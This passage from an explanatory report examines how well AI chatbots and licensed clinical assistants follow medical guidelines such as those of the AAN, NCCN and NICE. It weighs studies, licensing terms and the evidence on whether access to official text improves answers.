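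Sonar's answers that cited at least one non-professional source had half the odds of a higher rating (odds ratio 0.50, confidence interval 0.37 to 0.66). Those that cited the academy or its journals had roughly twice the odds (2.18, 1.64 to 2.89). Sonar-Pro's answers that cited the academy had much higher odds of a higher rating (odds ratio 6.85), though the statistical evidence was weaker than for Sonar. Non-professional sources had no significant effect on Sonar-Pro's ratings, and neither kind of source made a significant difference for Sonar-Reasoning-Pro.

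Difficult questions could produce these figures even if commentary did no harm. If a question is obscure, the search program may find only a health portal, and the model may get the answer wrong because the question is hard. Suppose, as an invented example, that the source has no effect on accuracy. A model answers 100 easy questions and gets 80 percent right, then answers 100 hard ones and gets 40 percent right. It cites a weak source for 30 of the easy questions and 70 of the hard ones.

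correct with a weak source: 30 × 0.8 + 70 × 0.4 = 52 of 100

correct without one: 70 × 0.8 + 30 × 0.4 = 68 of 100

odds ratio: (52 ÷ 48) ÷ (68 ÷ 32) ≈ 0.51

That is almost exactly the figure for Sonar, although the weak sources in the example did no harm.

The main comparison avoids this problem because each model answered the same questions with both kinds of search. The gains of 8 to 18 points are therefore much better evidence that the choice of sites affects the answers than the odds ratios are.

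### What else the restriction changed

It is less clear that the gains came from removing commentary, because the two permitted sites were also the source of the correct answers. The group had written the questions from the academy's guidelines and marked the models' answers against them. Limiting the search to those sites made the right document much easier to find and excluded research papers in other journals and guidelines from other countries. A model that followed a sound European guideline might lose marks for disagreeing with the American one.

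Masanneck acknowledges the overlap but doubts it was the main cause. The group had partly paraphrased the guidelines when writing the questions, and no model came close to a perfect score. OpenEvidence also did about as well as the restricted models while searching a much wider literature, which Masanneck takes as a sign that authoritative sources matter more than these two sites.

The OpenEvidence result also gives some reason to doubt that blogs and health portals were the main problem. OpenEvidence never cites non-professional sources, yet its 82.5 percent is barely above what Sonar-Pro and Sonar-Reasoning-Pro scored on the open web. This isn't decisive, because OpenEvidence may have a weaker language model. As a better test, Masanneck proposes asking the same American questions but limiting the search to European neurology guidelines. If scores still rose, source quality would be the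 likely reason for the original improvement, whereas a fall would suggest that the improvement came from the match between questions and sites.

For *Cultural bias in large language models' ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines* (2026), Bazerbachi, Bentegeac and colleagues wrote 30 cases in which an American guideline and one from elsewhere recommend different brain or spine imaging. For a suspected stroke, for example, American protocols favour a quick CT scan, while French ones favour early MRI. When the prompt named no guideline, OpenAI's o3, China's DeepSeek R1 and France's Mistral Large each followed the American advice in 27 of the 30 cases.

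The researchers then named the guideline to follow, once the American one and once the other, and compared three ways of answering. The percentages show how often each model followed the named guideline.

| Model | From memory | With web search | With the guideline attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 57 | 85 | 95 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 58 | 65 | 90 |
| Mistral Large | 55 | 73 | 87 |

When answering from memory, the models made most of their errors on the guidelines from outside the United States. On those, o3 scored 37 percent from memory, 80 percent with web search and 90 percent with the document. Web search helped DeepSeek far less.

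The last two columns differ by 10 to 25 points, which is the further gain when someone else found the right document. Like the Düsseldorf experiment, this one used the same questions throughout. It has the advantage that the prompt named the guideline, so a model couldn't lose marks for reasonably choosing another country's advice. But the experiment doesn't show why the search fell short. For example, the model may have found an unofficial summary or an old version, or the search tool may have been unable to open a PDF.

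### Were the official pages free?

The academy's guidelines appear to have been free to read when the Düsseldorf group ran its experiment. Under the rules in *Amendments to the 2017 Edition of the AAN Clinical Practice Guideline* (Rae-Grant, Messé and colleagues, 2019), a guideline too long for the journal *Neurology* appears in full only on the academy's website, and the journal prints a shorter version with a link to it.

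The benchmark's subjects include painful diabetic neuropathy, which is nerve pain caused by diabetes, and brain death. The American Academy of Neurology's page on painful diabetic neuropathy offers the full guideline and a summary for clinicians as PDFs. The complete report, *Oral and topical treatment of painful diabetic polyneuropathy practice guideline update*, by Price, Smith and colleagues, is on the same site. For brain death, Guideline Central's *AAN/AAP/CNS/SCCM Pediatric and Adult Brain Death/Death by Neurologic Criteria Guideline Summary* (2023) lists the full text as freely available in the journal. On the academy's general *Guidelines* page, only a set of digital pocket guides requires a member's login.

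Two examples don't prove that all 13 guidelines were open in March 2025. But restricting the search to the two sites could hardly have raised the scores if Perplexity had found mainly login pages there.

Official sites also contain outdated and incomplete text. The American Academy of Neurology's web page *Pediatric and Adult Brain Death/Death by Neurologic Criteria Consensus Practice Guideline* (2023) lists the topics the guideline covers and links to the article, but doesn't give the recommendations. The academy also keeps retired guidelines online for reference. A search limited to its site could return an outdated rule, or a summary that omits a condition. This may be one reason why 11 percent of even the best model's answers were inaccurate or wrong.

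Free reading doesn't mean free copying. According to the academy's *About Guidelines*, anyone who wants to reproduce a guideline needs the publisher's permission.

The official pages were open, so the models could already reach them when they searched the whole web. The gains of 8 to 18 points reflect how much worse the models did when the search program was left to choose among free sources, good and bad. At most, the gains measure how much commentary lowers scores when it competes with the official text. They don't measure the effect of the official text being missing.

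If a standard is paywalled, an unrestricted search would find commentary on it but not the standard itself, so accuracy could well suffer more. A search restricted to official sources might find only a catalogue page. Researchers could imitate a paywall by adding a third set-up in which the model searches the whole web except the academy's two sites. The drop in accuracy compared with the open web would estimate the effect of losing the official pages, although copies and long quotations elsewhere would make the drop smaller. The group didn't try this, but it would need only the same questions and a different filter.

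### Newer evidence

Nobody seems to have repeated the restricted search with 2026 models. Sonar-Reasoning-Pro, the best model in the experiment, used DeepSeek-R1, which is far behind today's leading models. The two stronger models each gained 7.9 points from the official sites, less than Sonar did, so the benefit might be smaller now. But two products are too few to establish a trend.

The Düsseldorf group reused its questions to test Prof. Valmed, a chatbot that searches a vetted medical database and is certified in Europe as a medical device (Kirschner, Epping and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating the First CE‐Marked LLM‐Based Chatbot for Evidence‐Based Neurology*). The chatbot answered 76 percent of the questions correctly, close to Sonar's score when it was limited to official sites. Like the OpenEvidence result, this suggests that vetted sources alone don't guarantee better answers than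 a good model gets from the open web.

Answers that cited one of the academy's guidelines had 1.65 times the odds of a higher rating, but the confidence interval ran from 0.66 to 4.12, so the true effect could be anything from a moderate disadvantage to a large benefit. Kirschner and colleagues ran this test in June 2025, so it isn't evidence about newer models. They warn that the questions and sample answers were already public by then, so Prof. Valmed's underlying model may have been trained on them.

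The best recent evidence comes from Google's AI Overviews, the answers that appear above ordinary search results. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) sent Google 3,611 health questions in September 2026. They used GPT-4.1 to grade the answers against doctors' lists of what a good answer should contain and avoid.

Compared with the top five ordinary results, the Overviews relied more on commercial health publishers such as WebMD and Healthline and less on government and academic sites. The quality of the pages an answer cited was barely related to the answer's score. The correlation was 0.10 using one checklist of page quality and −0.05 using another, where 0 means no relation, 1 means a perfect one, and a negative value means that better pages went with worse answers.

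The checklists mainly measure a page's presentation, such as whether it names a qualified author, gives a date and discloses its funding. A page can do all of this and still misstate a guideline. The comparison is also between different questions, so it has the same weakness as the odds ratios for Sonar. It provides weaker evidence than a restricted search would, but it covers far more questions and a current product.

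The citations may not show where an answer came from. After correcting for errors in their automatic checker, Agnoli and colleagues estimate that the cited pages supported only about 57 percent of the statements that had citations. When a parent asked whether to call a doctor about a child who had bumped their head, the Overview included advice to keep the child awake, which was not in any of the cited pages. Answers without citations scored about as well as those with them, earning 40 percent of the available points for accuracy and completeness compared with 39 percent.

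Google's Gemini may write much of its answer from what it learned in training, then look for matching pages. If so, better search results would change the citations more than the advice. Commentary could still affect the answer, because Gemini may have trained on the same health websites. Limiting the search to official sites would then do little to correct the answer. Agnoli and colleagues couldn't test this explanation. Doing so would require asking Gemini the same questions with its search turned off.

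## Cancer guidelines: free to read, barred to AI, then licensed

The National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of American cancer centres, publishes the guidelines that American cancer doctors rely on most. They are free, but readers have to log in and accept a contract that forbids AI use, whereas the official pages in the neurology experiment were open to anyone, including search programs. In November 2025 the NCCN licensed the guidelines to one AI company, but general chatbots still have no right to use them under the standard terms.

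### What readers agree to

Anyone can read NCCN's guidelines for free after registering and accepting its *End-User License Agreement*. The agreement lets readers view the text for their own education and lets clinicians consult it when treating patients. It forbids using the content "as an input to, or in connection with any development, testing, training" or support of AI software, unless NCCN agrees in writing. The agreement's copyright notice is dated 2025, but it is unclear when NCCN added the AI clause.

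The clause applies to ordinary users as well as AI companies. An oncologist who pastes a page into a chatbot to ask whether a patient qualifies for a drug is using the page as an input. So is a patient who uploads one of NCCN's plain-language patient versions, because the agreement covers those too. Researchers also need permission to put guideline text in a prompt to test a model.

The login also keeps crawlers out, as it does with the NFPA's codes. NCCN lets other websites link to it without permission only if the link is non-commercial and goes to its home page.

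The official text could still reach training data through other publications, but NCCN limits this as well. Academic authors can generally cite a guideline for non-commercial purposes without asking, but they need permission to reproduce its flowcharts, tables or long passages. Since NCCN sets out most of its treatment advice in flowcharts, an author who doesn't ask has to describe them in words. The free literature therefore probably contains much more paraphrase than official text, as the second link of the paywall hypothesis suggests. NCCN's own journal prints some guideline material, so some of the official wording does appear in the literature.

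### ChatGPT in 2023

The best-known test of a chatbot against these guidelines is now mainly of historical interest. Chen, Kann and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots for Cancer Treatment Information*, wrote 26 short descriptions of breast, prostate and lung cancers, some with the extent of the disease and some without. They put each description into four differently worded questions:

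26 × 4 = 104 prompts

ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, answered from memory. Three oncologists judged each answer, and the majority view counted. Every treatment an answer recommended had to be an option in the guidelines, but the answer didn't have to list every suitable one.

ChatGPT recommended treatments in 102 of the 104 answers, and each of those answers included at least one that the guidelines allowed. But 35 of those 102 (34 percent) also included at least one that departed from the guidelines. In 13 of the 104 answers (12.5 percent), ChatGPT invented a treatment, meaning one that was not part of any recommended treatment. Chen and colleagues warn that even experts find it hard to spot a wrong recommendation among correct ones.

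The wording of the question made a difference:

| Question | Answers with a departure, out of 26 | Answers with an invented treatment, out of 26 |
|---|---|---|
| What is a recommended treatment for … according to NCCN? | 5 | 1 |
| What is a recommended treatment for …? | 11 | 3 |
| How do you treat …? | 11 | 3 |
| What is the treatment for …? | 8 | 6 |

ChatGPT did best when the question named NCCN. This suggests it had learned to connect some treatments with the guidelines, though possibly from articles that cite them. With only 26 answers per wording, part of the difference may be due to chance.

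It also did much better on breast cancer than on small cell lung cancer, which is rarer. Departures appeared in 2 of 20 answers on breast cancer and 7 of 12 on small cell lung cancer. People write far more about breast cancer, so the result fits NanoKnow's evidence that models recall common facts better. But the 12 lung cancer answers cover only three descriptions, too few to rely on.

Outdated training data can't explain the errors, because Chen and colleagues marked the answers against guidelines from 2021, the year the model's training data ended. They also checked later guidelines, and none had adopted any of the invented treatments. Many of the inventions were local treatments for advanced cancer. ChatGPT may have learned this from summaries that left out the stage of the disease, or may have mixed up correct advice for two stages. The study can't distinguish between these explanations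 because the researchers didn't trace the errors to a source.

### Newer models and harder questions

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, gave 1,586 questions based on NCCN's guidelines as of March 2026 to nine newer models, released between June 2025 and April 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, with 37 percent fully correct. GPT-5.5 got 30 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 16 percent. On 567 of the questions, or 36 percent, no model gave a fully correct answer.

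ChatGPT only had to name treatments that the guidelines allowed, while the newer models had to find the correct next step at a particular point in a flowchart. The results therefore don't mean that models have become worse since 2023. The table leaves out three questions of a sixth type.

| What the question tested | Number of questions | Best model, % correct | Solved by no model, % |
|---|---|---|---|
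| Deciding between permitted treatments | 920 | 50 | 22 |
| Noticing that patient information is missing | 348 | 24 | 47 |
| Asking for evidence to decide between pathways | 69 | 45 | 35 |
| Moving to another section of the same guideline | 136 | 14 | 77 |
| Choosing the right pathway at the start | 110 | 19 | 65 |

For the first three types, which make up 84 percent of the questions, the model was supposed to ask for more information before acting. For example, the guidelines allow two drug combinations, FOLFOX and CAPOX, after surgery for stage III colon cancer. The choice depends on the patient's other illnesses, how well they tolerate one of the drugs, and how long they are willing to be treated. A model that immediately picked a reasonable combination could lose marks. The low scores partly measure whether models ask for the right facts, and many of the answers marked down may have been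 medically sound.

A computer program marked the answers, and two oncologists who checked a sample agreed with 93 percent of its verdicts. The program also gave partial credit, and at least one of the nine models earned some on all but nine of the guideline questions. But answers to the unsolved questions usually earned little credit, so most were not close to correct.

The models did worst on questions where the patient's situation called for a different part of the guidelines. If breast cancer spreads to the brain, for instance, the doctor has to move from the section on drug treatment for the whole body to the one on brain metastases. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models lack judgement rather than knowledge, and that more training data probably won't help.

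That conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. Knowing which section comes next depends partly on knowing how NCCN organises its guidelines. An article that summarises the recommended drugs would probably leave this out, so a model that had learned from such articles might fail in the same way. Zhang and colleagues would have had to repeat the questions with the relevant flowcharts in the prompt to separate the two explanations, but they did not.

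They do have good evidence that some errors had another cause. In 3 to 9 percent of questions, depending on the model, the model mentioned the correct next step in its reasoning but didn't choose it as its final answer. Missing text can't explain those errors. It also doesn't obviously explain why GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview acted too early on about 21 percent of the questions, compared with 4 to 8 percent for the other seven models. AI companies have since released stronger models, which may do better.

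### Models and public guidelines

CPGBench, a much larger test, gives some reason to doubt that restricted access is the main problem. If it were, models should do well on public guidelines. For *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026) extracted 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guidelines published between 2015 and August 2025. Canada and the United Kingdom each supplied 22 percent of the recommendations, Germany 19 percent, the United States 13 percent and Australia 12 percent. The rest came from Japan, mainland China, Hong Kong, Taiwan, the World Health Organization and a European society for digestive disorders.

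For each recommendation, the model DeepSeek-R1 wrote a conversation in which a doctor gives the advice to a patient. Tan and colleagues showed eight models the whole conversation and asked them to list the recommendations in it and the titles of the guidelines they came from. They also cut the conversation off just before the doctor gave the advice and had the models write the doctor's next reply. GPT-4o marked the results.

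| Model | Found the recommendation, % | Named the guideline, % | Gave the advice, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79 | 30 | 63 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90 | 13 | 50 |
| GPT-4o | 83 | 8 | 42 |
| Llama 3 8B | 79 | 5 | 22 |

The other four models fell between the highest and lowest figures in the last column. On 6,632 recommendations where a mistake could quickly cause severe harm, all eight models gave the right advice slightly less often than they did overall. GPT-5 scored 61 percent on these, compared with 63 percent overall.

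The first column is a poor measure of what the models had memorised, because the recommendation was already in the conversation. DeepSeek-R1 may also have had an advantage, since it had written the conversations it was searching for advice. Naming the guideline is a better test of memory, and even GPT-5 usually failed to do so.

Whether a model gives the recommended advice is the measure closest to what a patient needs, but it is also imperfect. The marker looked for one particular recommendation in one reply, and a good doctor might have raised something else first. A model can also give the right advice without having seen the guideline. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, could follow a flu-vaccine guideline from August 2024 because an earlier edition also recommended yearly vaccination for nearly everyone aged six months or older.

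Tan and colleagues used only publicly available guidelines in CPGBench, and NCCN's website was not among their sources, so the benchmark can't show whether models do better on more open guidelines. Public access wasn't enough to make models reliable, since even the best one gave the expected advice less than two-thirds of the time. How well known the publisher is may matter more. Most models were better at naming guidelines from Britain, the United States and the World Health Organization than those from elsewhere, and four of the eight couldn't name any from the European digestive society.

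Even public guidelines often come with limits on copying. Most of the medical organisations forbid redistribution, so Tan and colleagues didn't release their collection. They published a list of the websites instead and promised the code for downloading the documents, to let other researchers rebuild it.

### The OpenEvidence licence

OpenEvidence, the search assistant for clinicians included in the neurology experiment, now has a license to use NCCN's text. The ASCO Post's *NCCN Guidelines to Be Integrated Into OpenEvidence's Medical AI Platform* reported the agreement in November 2025. The license covers the guidelines and related material from NCCN's journal, and lets doctors search them by asking questions in plain English.

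OpenEvidence began including the guidelines in its answers in April 2026. It says its model interprets NCCN's flowcharts, finds the one most relevant to the question and presents it with research articles and a link to the original. NCCN did its own quality checks on the cancer content. The announcement gives no accuracy figures, so it doesn't show how much the licensed text improves the answers.

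The licence addresses two parts of the paywall hypothesis. OpenEvidence can retrieve the primary text, so it doesn't have to rely on commentary, and a doctor can follow the link to check the answer. But the model still has to choose the right flowchart and read it correctly. Zhang and colleagues found that general models were worst at choosing between pathways, which the licence alone doesn't fix.

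The agreement also mainly helps people who could already use the guidelines. A community oncologist who works for OpenEvidence said in the announcement that tracing the decision trees by hand could take a lot of time and effort. Sparing doctors this work is useful, but patients usually turn to general chatbots. Flinn (2026), in *Patients With Cancer Are Building AI Tools to Provide Second Opinions*, reports that carers increasingly use these chatbots for referrals, appointments and forms, more than for treatment decisions. Some people outside medicine have built free tools that rank treatments by a tumour's genetics. Regulators haven't cleared these tools, and NCCN's terms would forbid their makers from using its guidelines without an agreement.

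A company that runs a general chatbot could ask NCCN for a licence too. Without one, the chatbot can still draw on journal articles that discuss the guidelines, and on cancer guidelines from other organisations. CPGBench's sources include free guidelines from Alberta, Manitoba and Saskatchewan. These may be sound but recommend different drugs from NCCN, and an American patient's insurer may follow NCCN.

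### NICE and its terms for AI

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), England's main guideline publisher, gives human readers more freedom but is almost as strict about AI. It writes guidance for the National Health Service and puts it on open web pages. Its open content licence lets anyone in the United Kingdom copy the guidance, translate it and even sell products that contain it, as long as they name the source and don't change the wording of individual recommendations.

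That licence excludes AI. NICE requires written permission and a signed agreement for any AI use, and charges a fee if the use is international. Applicants must explain how they will use the content and where the results will appear. Using the British National Formulary, a reference book on medicines, requires separate permission from its copyright owner.

An archived page gives an idea of what a foreign company might have to pay. NICE charged overseas customers £40,000 a year to receive its content and updates:

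4 × £40,000 = £160,000 for a full four-year licence

These fees covered the supply of content in general, and NICE was reviewing them at the time, so the current price for AI use may be different. A large AI company could easily afford one publisher's fee, but a small charity building a tool for patients might not be able to. A tool covering all of medicine would need agreements with many publishers.

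The two publishers' restrictions probably affect training data differently. NCCN's login stops a crawler, whereas NICE's pages are open to any crawler whose operator ignores the terms or believes that copyright law allows the copying. NICE's licence states that it doesn't limit exceptions such as fair dealing, the British counterpart of fair use. NICE supplied all the British guidelines in CPGBench, and most models could name those more often than guidelines from most other places. The AI restriction hasn't kept NICE's guidelines out of the models, which may have learned the titles from NICE's pages or from the many articles that cite them.

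### The case for the restrictions

NCCN's user agreement doesn't give a reason for the AI clause, but its other policies suggest that it wants control partly to keep people from using outdated advice. Cancer treatment changes quickly, and NCCN asks anyone who reproduces its guidelines to use the newest version. According to NCCN's *Embargo policy*, some licensees can receive updates before publication so that their software is accurate on the day the updates are published.

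This is a strong argument against training on the guidelines but a weaker one against retrieval, which would let a chatbot open the current version for each question.

NCCN also wants to avoid blame for mistakes. Its agreement disclaims responsibility for any harm, including death, and forbids anyone to claim that a modified version comes from NCCN. A chatbot could easily do that by attributing its own faulty summary to the guidelines. *Use of our content for AI purposes*, from NICE, similarly disclaims liability for what others produce from NICE's content. A licence lets the publisher check the product first, as NCCN did with OpenEvidence.

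The third reason is that NCCN has licensing income to lose. NCCN's *Health Information Technology Licenses* calls the guidelines "a valuable asset" and requires a licence for commercial use. If every chatbot could use them for free, software companies would have less reason to pay. Unlike ASTM, NCCN has no sales of individual copies to protect, because it lets people read its text for free.

### Does the ban make chatbots worse?

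The main objection to the ban is that people will ask general chatbots about cancer anyway, and those chatbots will be left with older versions of the guidelines or other people's accounts of them. The objection is clearly right about access, because a chatbot company that follows NCCN's terms can't retrieve the current text without an agreement.

There is much less evidence that this leads to worse answers. Chen and colleagues found errors but didn't test whether the model had learned them from commentary or an old edition. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how much the official text would help. CPGBench found that models also often fail to give the advice in public guidelines, so removing NCCN's restrictions might improve chatbots less than critics hope.

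The best evidence for the objection comes from the tests on hepatitis B and imaging guidelines, in which models did better with the official document attached. Access to NCCN's text would therefore probably help a chatbot. But the tests don't show how much harm the ban does, because a chatbot that searches the web might find an accurate, recent summary of the same advice.

Researchers could measure this by asking a chatbot the same questions about NCCN's guidelines twice, once with ordinary web search and once with the current text attached. They would also have to check whether each page the chatbot cited misstated the guideline or described an old version. Repeating the test with free cancer guidelines from Canada would show whether the gap between the two sets of answers is larger for NCCN's. But NCCN gives out old versions only on request and for certain purposes, and its ban on "testing"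 means it would have to approve the experiment.

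## Licensed clinical assistants against general models

If chatbots get rules wrong mainly because they lack the official text, assistants with licensed medical text should beat general models. Two studies from June 2026 compared them on doctors' questions and reached opposite results. Researchers at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, ranked three general models above the assistants OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. A second group ranked OpenEvidence above three general models, but OpenEvidence had helped run that study.

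### What the two assistants hold

OpenEvidence gets some of its medical literature through agreements with publishers. *OpenEvidence at ISMPP Annual* (Nobes, Sanders and colleagues, 2026) lists the *New England Journal of Medicine* and the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews among OpenEvidence's partners. According to Contrary Research, an investor's research service, the agreement with the *New England Journal* dates from February 2025 and one with the American Medical Association's journal dates from June 2025. Since April 2026 OpenEvidence has also had the NCCN's cancer guidelines.

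UpToDate Expert AI belongs to Wolters Kluwer, which publishes UpToDate, a reference work for doctors. Wolters Kluwer's *UpToDate Clinical Intelligence Model* describes a set of peer-reviewed articles by practising clinicians and an AI layer that answers from them. The articles are secondary commentary, since they summarise trials and other organisations' guidelines. A good result for Expert AI would therefore show the value of careful commentary more than that of official text.

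Expert AI's instructions allow it to use only UpToDate's content, and Wolters Kluwer designed it to avoid answering if its search finds nothing relevant. Some information still comes from the underlying model's memory. Dardas, Rabinowitz and colleagues, in *A Measured Approach to Evaluating AI at the Point of Care*, a Wolters Kluwer paper, checked 15,681 statements from its answers and flagged 608 as possibly from outside UpToDate:

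608 ÷ 15,681 ≈ 3.9 percent

Their test also flags 1 to 4 percent of statements by mistake, so the true share may be close to zero.

### The NYU study

The NYU study, *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, 2026), appeared in *Nature Medicine* on 12 June 2026. It compared the two assistants with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The general models could search the web, so the study compared licensed libraries with the open web, not with the models' memory alone.

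The first test used 500 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a public collection in the style of the American medical licensing exam. The third used 100 questions that clinicians had typed into the hospital's own secure version of GPT. Twelve clinicians rated the answers from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written them.

| System | Exam questions, % correct | Clinicians' questions, average rating | Questions refused, % |
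|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97.4 | 3.54 | 1–3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.2 | 3.62 | 1–3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 3.52 | 1–3 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 3.24 | 1–3 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 3.17 | 19 |

On the exam, Claude got only three more questions right than OpenEvidence, 451 to 448. The gap was clearer on the clinicians' questions, and all 12 raters ranked the general models above the two assistants. Google's free AI Overviews averaged 3.27, about the same as the assistants. The raters often disagreed about individual answers, though usually by no more than one point.

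The second test used 500 prompts from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations with marking criteria from doctors, and the general models won again. The first version of *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reported scores of 88 to 97 percent for slightly older general models and about 75 percent for the two assistants. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 marked the answers. After reviewers objected, the researchers replaced it with a majority vote of GPT-5.2, Gemini and Claude, the same general models they were testing.

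### Errors and refusals

When raters gave a low score to an answer to one of the clinicians' questions, they could add a note. A reviewer asked for an analysis of the errors, so the researchers sorted 101 of these notes into types. One note could count under several types, and the totals include three types that the table leaves out.

| System | Factual error | Incomplete content | Safety-critical omission | Disorganised | Total |
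|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 19 |
| OpenEvidence | 4 | 15 | 12 | 13 | 52 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 2 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 20 |

In their optional notes, raters reported about as many factual errors for OpenEvidence as for GPT-5.2 and Claude, but many more omissions and disorganised answers. Because the notes were optional, these counts aren't error rates. Vishwanath attributes OpenEvidence's low clarity score to poor communication rather than a lack of knowledge. That seems too kind, because leaving out a safety warning is more than poor communication. The systems did not differ significantly in the harmful content and invented facts that raters flagged separately.

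The table leaves out refusals, which may explain most of Expert AI's low average. Suppose the raters gave all 19 refusals the lowest mark, 1. The average for the 81 questions it did answer would then be:

(3.17 − 0.19 × 1) ÷ 0.81 ≈ 3.68

That is slightly above Gemini's average for all its responses. If the refusals averaged 2 instead, the other answers would average 3.44, slightly below the general models. Expert AI may therefore have done about as well as the general models when it answered.

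A refusal can be better than a wrong answer. A doctor who gets no answer about a drug dose can look it up elsewhere, whereas a confident wrong dose could harm a patient. But a refusal is little use if the general models answer the same question correctly, and the raters found no significant difference in harm.

### The makers' replies

Both companies rejected the study. According to Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering*, OpenEvidence's main technical objection was that the general models had probably seen the test questions in training. Wolters Kluwer had made the same point about medical exams in May, before the study came out, and the journal's reviewers also thought this was likely. This is a good reason to discount the exam and HealthBench scores, but not the results on the clinicians' questions, which had never been public.

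The exam scores are also out of date. The researchers collected the assistants' exam and HealthBench answers between September and November 2025 but the general models' in February 2026. Bruce (2026) reports in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* that OpenEvidence's newer Darwin model has since scored 100 percent on MedQA. This score is also hard to interpret if the questions had leaked into training data.

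Another objection is that raters may prefer answers that merely sound good. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who wasn't involved in the study, told Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, that she wasn't surprised clinicians liked general models, because they are more fluent and conversational. She still found the clinicians' questions one of the most compelling parts of the study. Wolters Kluwer complained that the sample was small, that others couldn't reproduce the study, and that it had no rigorous clinical standard for marking answers. The last complaint matters most here, because a rater who doesn't check a guideline can easily miss an exception the answer left out.

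OpenEvidence also alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest and demanded a retraction. It claimed that the researchers had asked for access to its system to build a competing product, and that the paper appeared after the company declined. Eric Oermann, the senior researcher, replied that the team had disclosed its relevant interests and stood by the results. The first version of the paper discloses that Oermann consulted for Google, which makes Gemini.

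### Real-POCQi

The study that favoured OpenEvidence is a preprint, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026). Its benchmark, Real-POCQi, consists of 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence in one week of June 2026, such as what size separates a lung nodule from a mass. An AI model lightly reworded the questions to remove identifying details.

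The researchers compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, all with web search turned on. A doctor in the relevant specialty saw two answers side by side, without the systems' names, and judged which was better on five measures. In all, 149 doctors from 36 states made 1,156 comparisons.

A system's score is the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost. For example, when doctors compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5 for accuracy, they preferred OpenEvidence 45.0 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 14.7 percent of the time, and called the rest a tie:

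45.0 − 14.7 = 30.3

The next table averages such differences over each system's three opponents, using only doctors who saw the answers without citations.

| Measure | OpenEvidence | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 24.7 | −2.1 | −1.5 | −21.1 |
| Clinical usefulness | 29.6 | 3.5 | −13.7 | −19.4 |
| Quality of sources | 38.8 | −2.7 | −14.1 | −22.1 |
| Ease of checking | 26.2 | 0.5 | −8.6 | −18.0 |
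| Completeness | 30.9 | 3.1 | −3.8 | −30.2 |

OpenEvidence won on every measure, but often by a small margin. Its lead on accuracy shrinks to 9.6 points if we count only the comparisons where a doctor called one answer "much better". Its largest lead was on the quality of sources, even though these doctors couldn't see the citations, so they must have judged from the wording, perhaps from a guideline named in the text. Among the doctors who did see citations, that lead was larger, at 59.3 points, though the citation style may have revealed which system wrote each answer.

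OpenEvidence supplied the study's questions, helped plan the data collection, ran the survey and paid the doctors who took part. The researchers, who had no affiliation with the company, specified the statistical analysis in advance and carried it out without knowing which system was which.

The survey may have attracted people who liked the product. OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 doctors, of whom 214 responded (1.8 percent) and 149 completed the evaluation. About half of these had OpenEvidence accounts. But doctors without accounts also preferred its answers for accuracy, by 22.6 points compared with 33.8 among account holders. Familiarity may therefore have inflated the lead, but doesn't fully explain it.

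### Why the results conflict

Feng and colleagues suggest that the questions doctors ask differ between the two kinds of tool. NYU's questions came from a version of GPT and Feng's came from OpenEvidence, so each set may suit the kind of tool it came from. Adam Rodman, a doctor who directs AI programmes at a medical education centre, described such a habit to Spichak, with OpenEvidence used for a simple lookup such as a drug dose and a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case.

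The choice of questions can't fully explain the different results, because both groups also used HealthBench. OpenEvidence did much worse than the general models on it in the NYU study, but on 187 HealthBench questions in the other study, doctors preferred OpenEvidence's answers by 14.1 points for accuracy. The two groups drew different samples, and OpenEvidence may have improved between September 2025 and June 2026. They also marked answers differently, with AI models checking them against a list of criteria at NYU and doctors choosing between two answers in the second study.

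Feng and colleagues had the three general models judge the same pairs of answers as the doctors. The models usually agreed that OpenEvidence was best but ranked the others differently, and GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers. This is another reason to give the NYU team's HealthBench results less weight than its clinicians' ratings, although marking answers against a list leaves less room for favouritism than choosing the better of two.

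Answer length also affected the doctors' judgments. GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83 percent of its comparisons, and when it gave the longer one, it did not trail on accuracy. Doctors may have mistaken detail for accuracy, or the longer answers may have been better. OpenEvidence still led on accuracy by 17.2 points when its answer was shorter, so length alone doesn't explain its win.

These conflicting results give little basis for claiming that either kind of tool is generally more accurate. The NYU clinicians' ratings are more independent of the companies, while Real-POCQi has more questions and raters and matches raters to questions better. Both also evaluated the products at one point in time, and those products change every few months.

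### Does the licensed text help?

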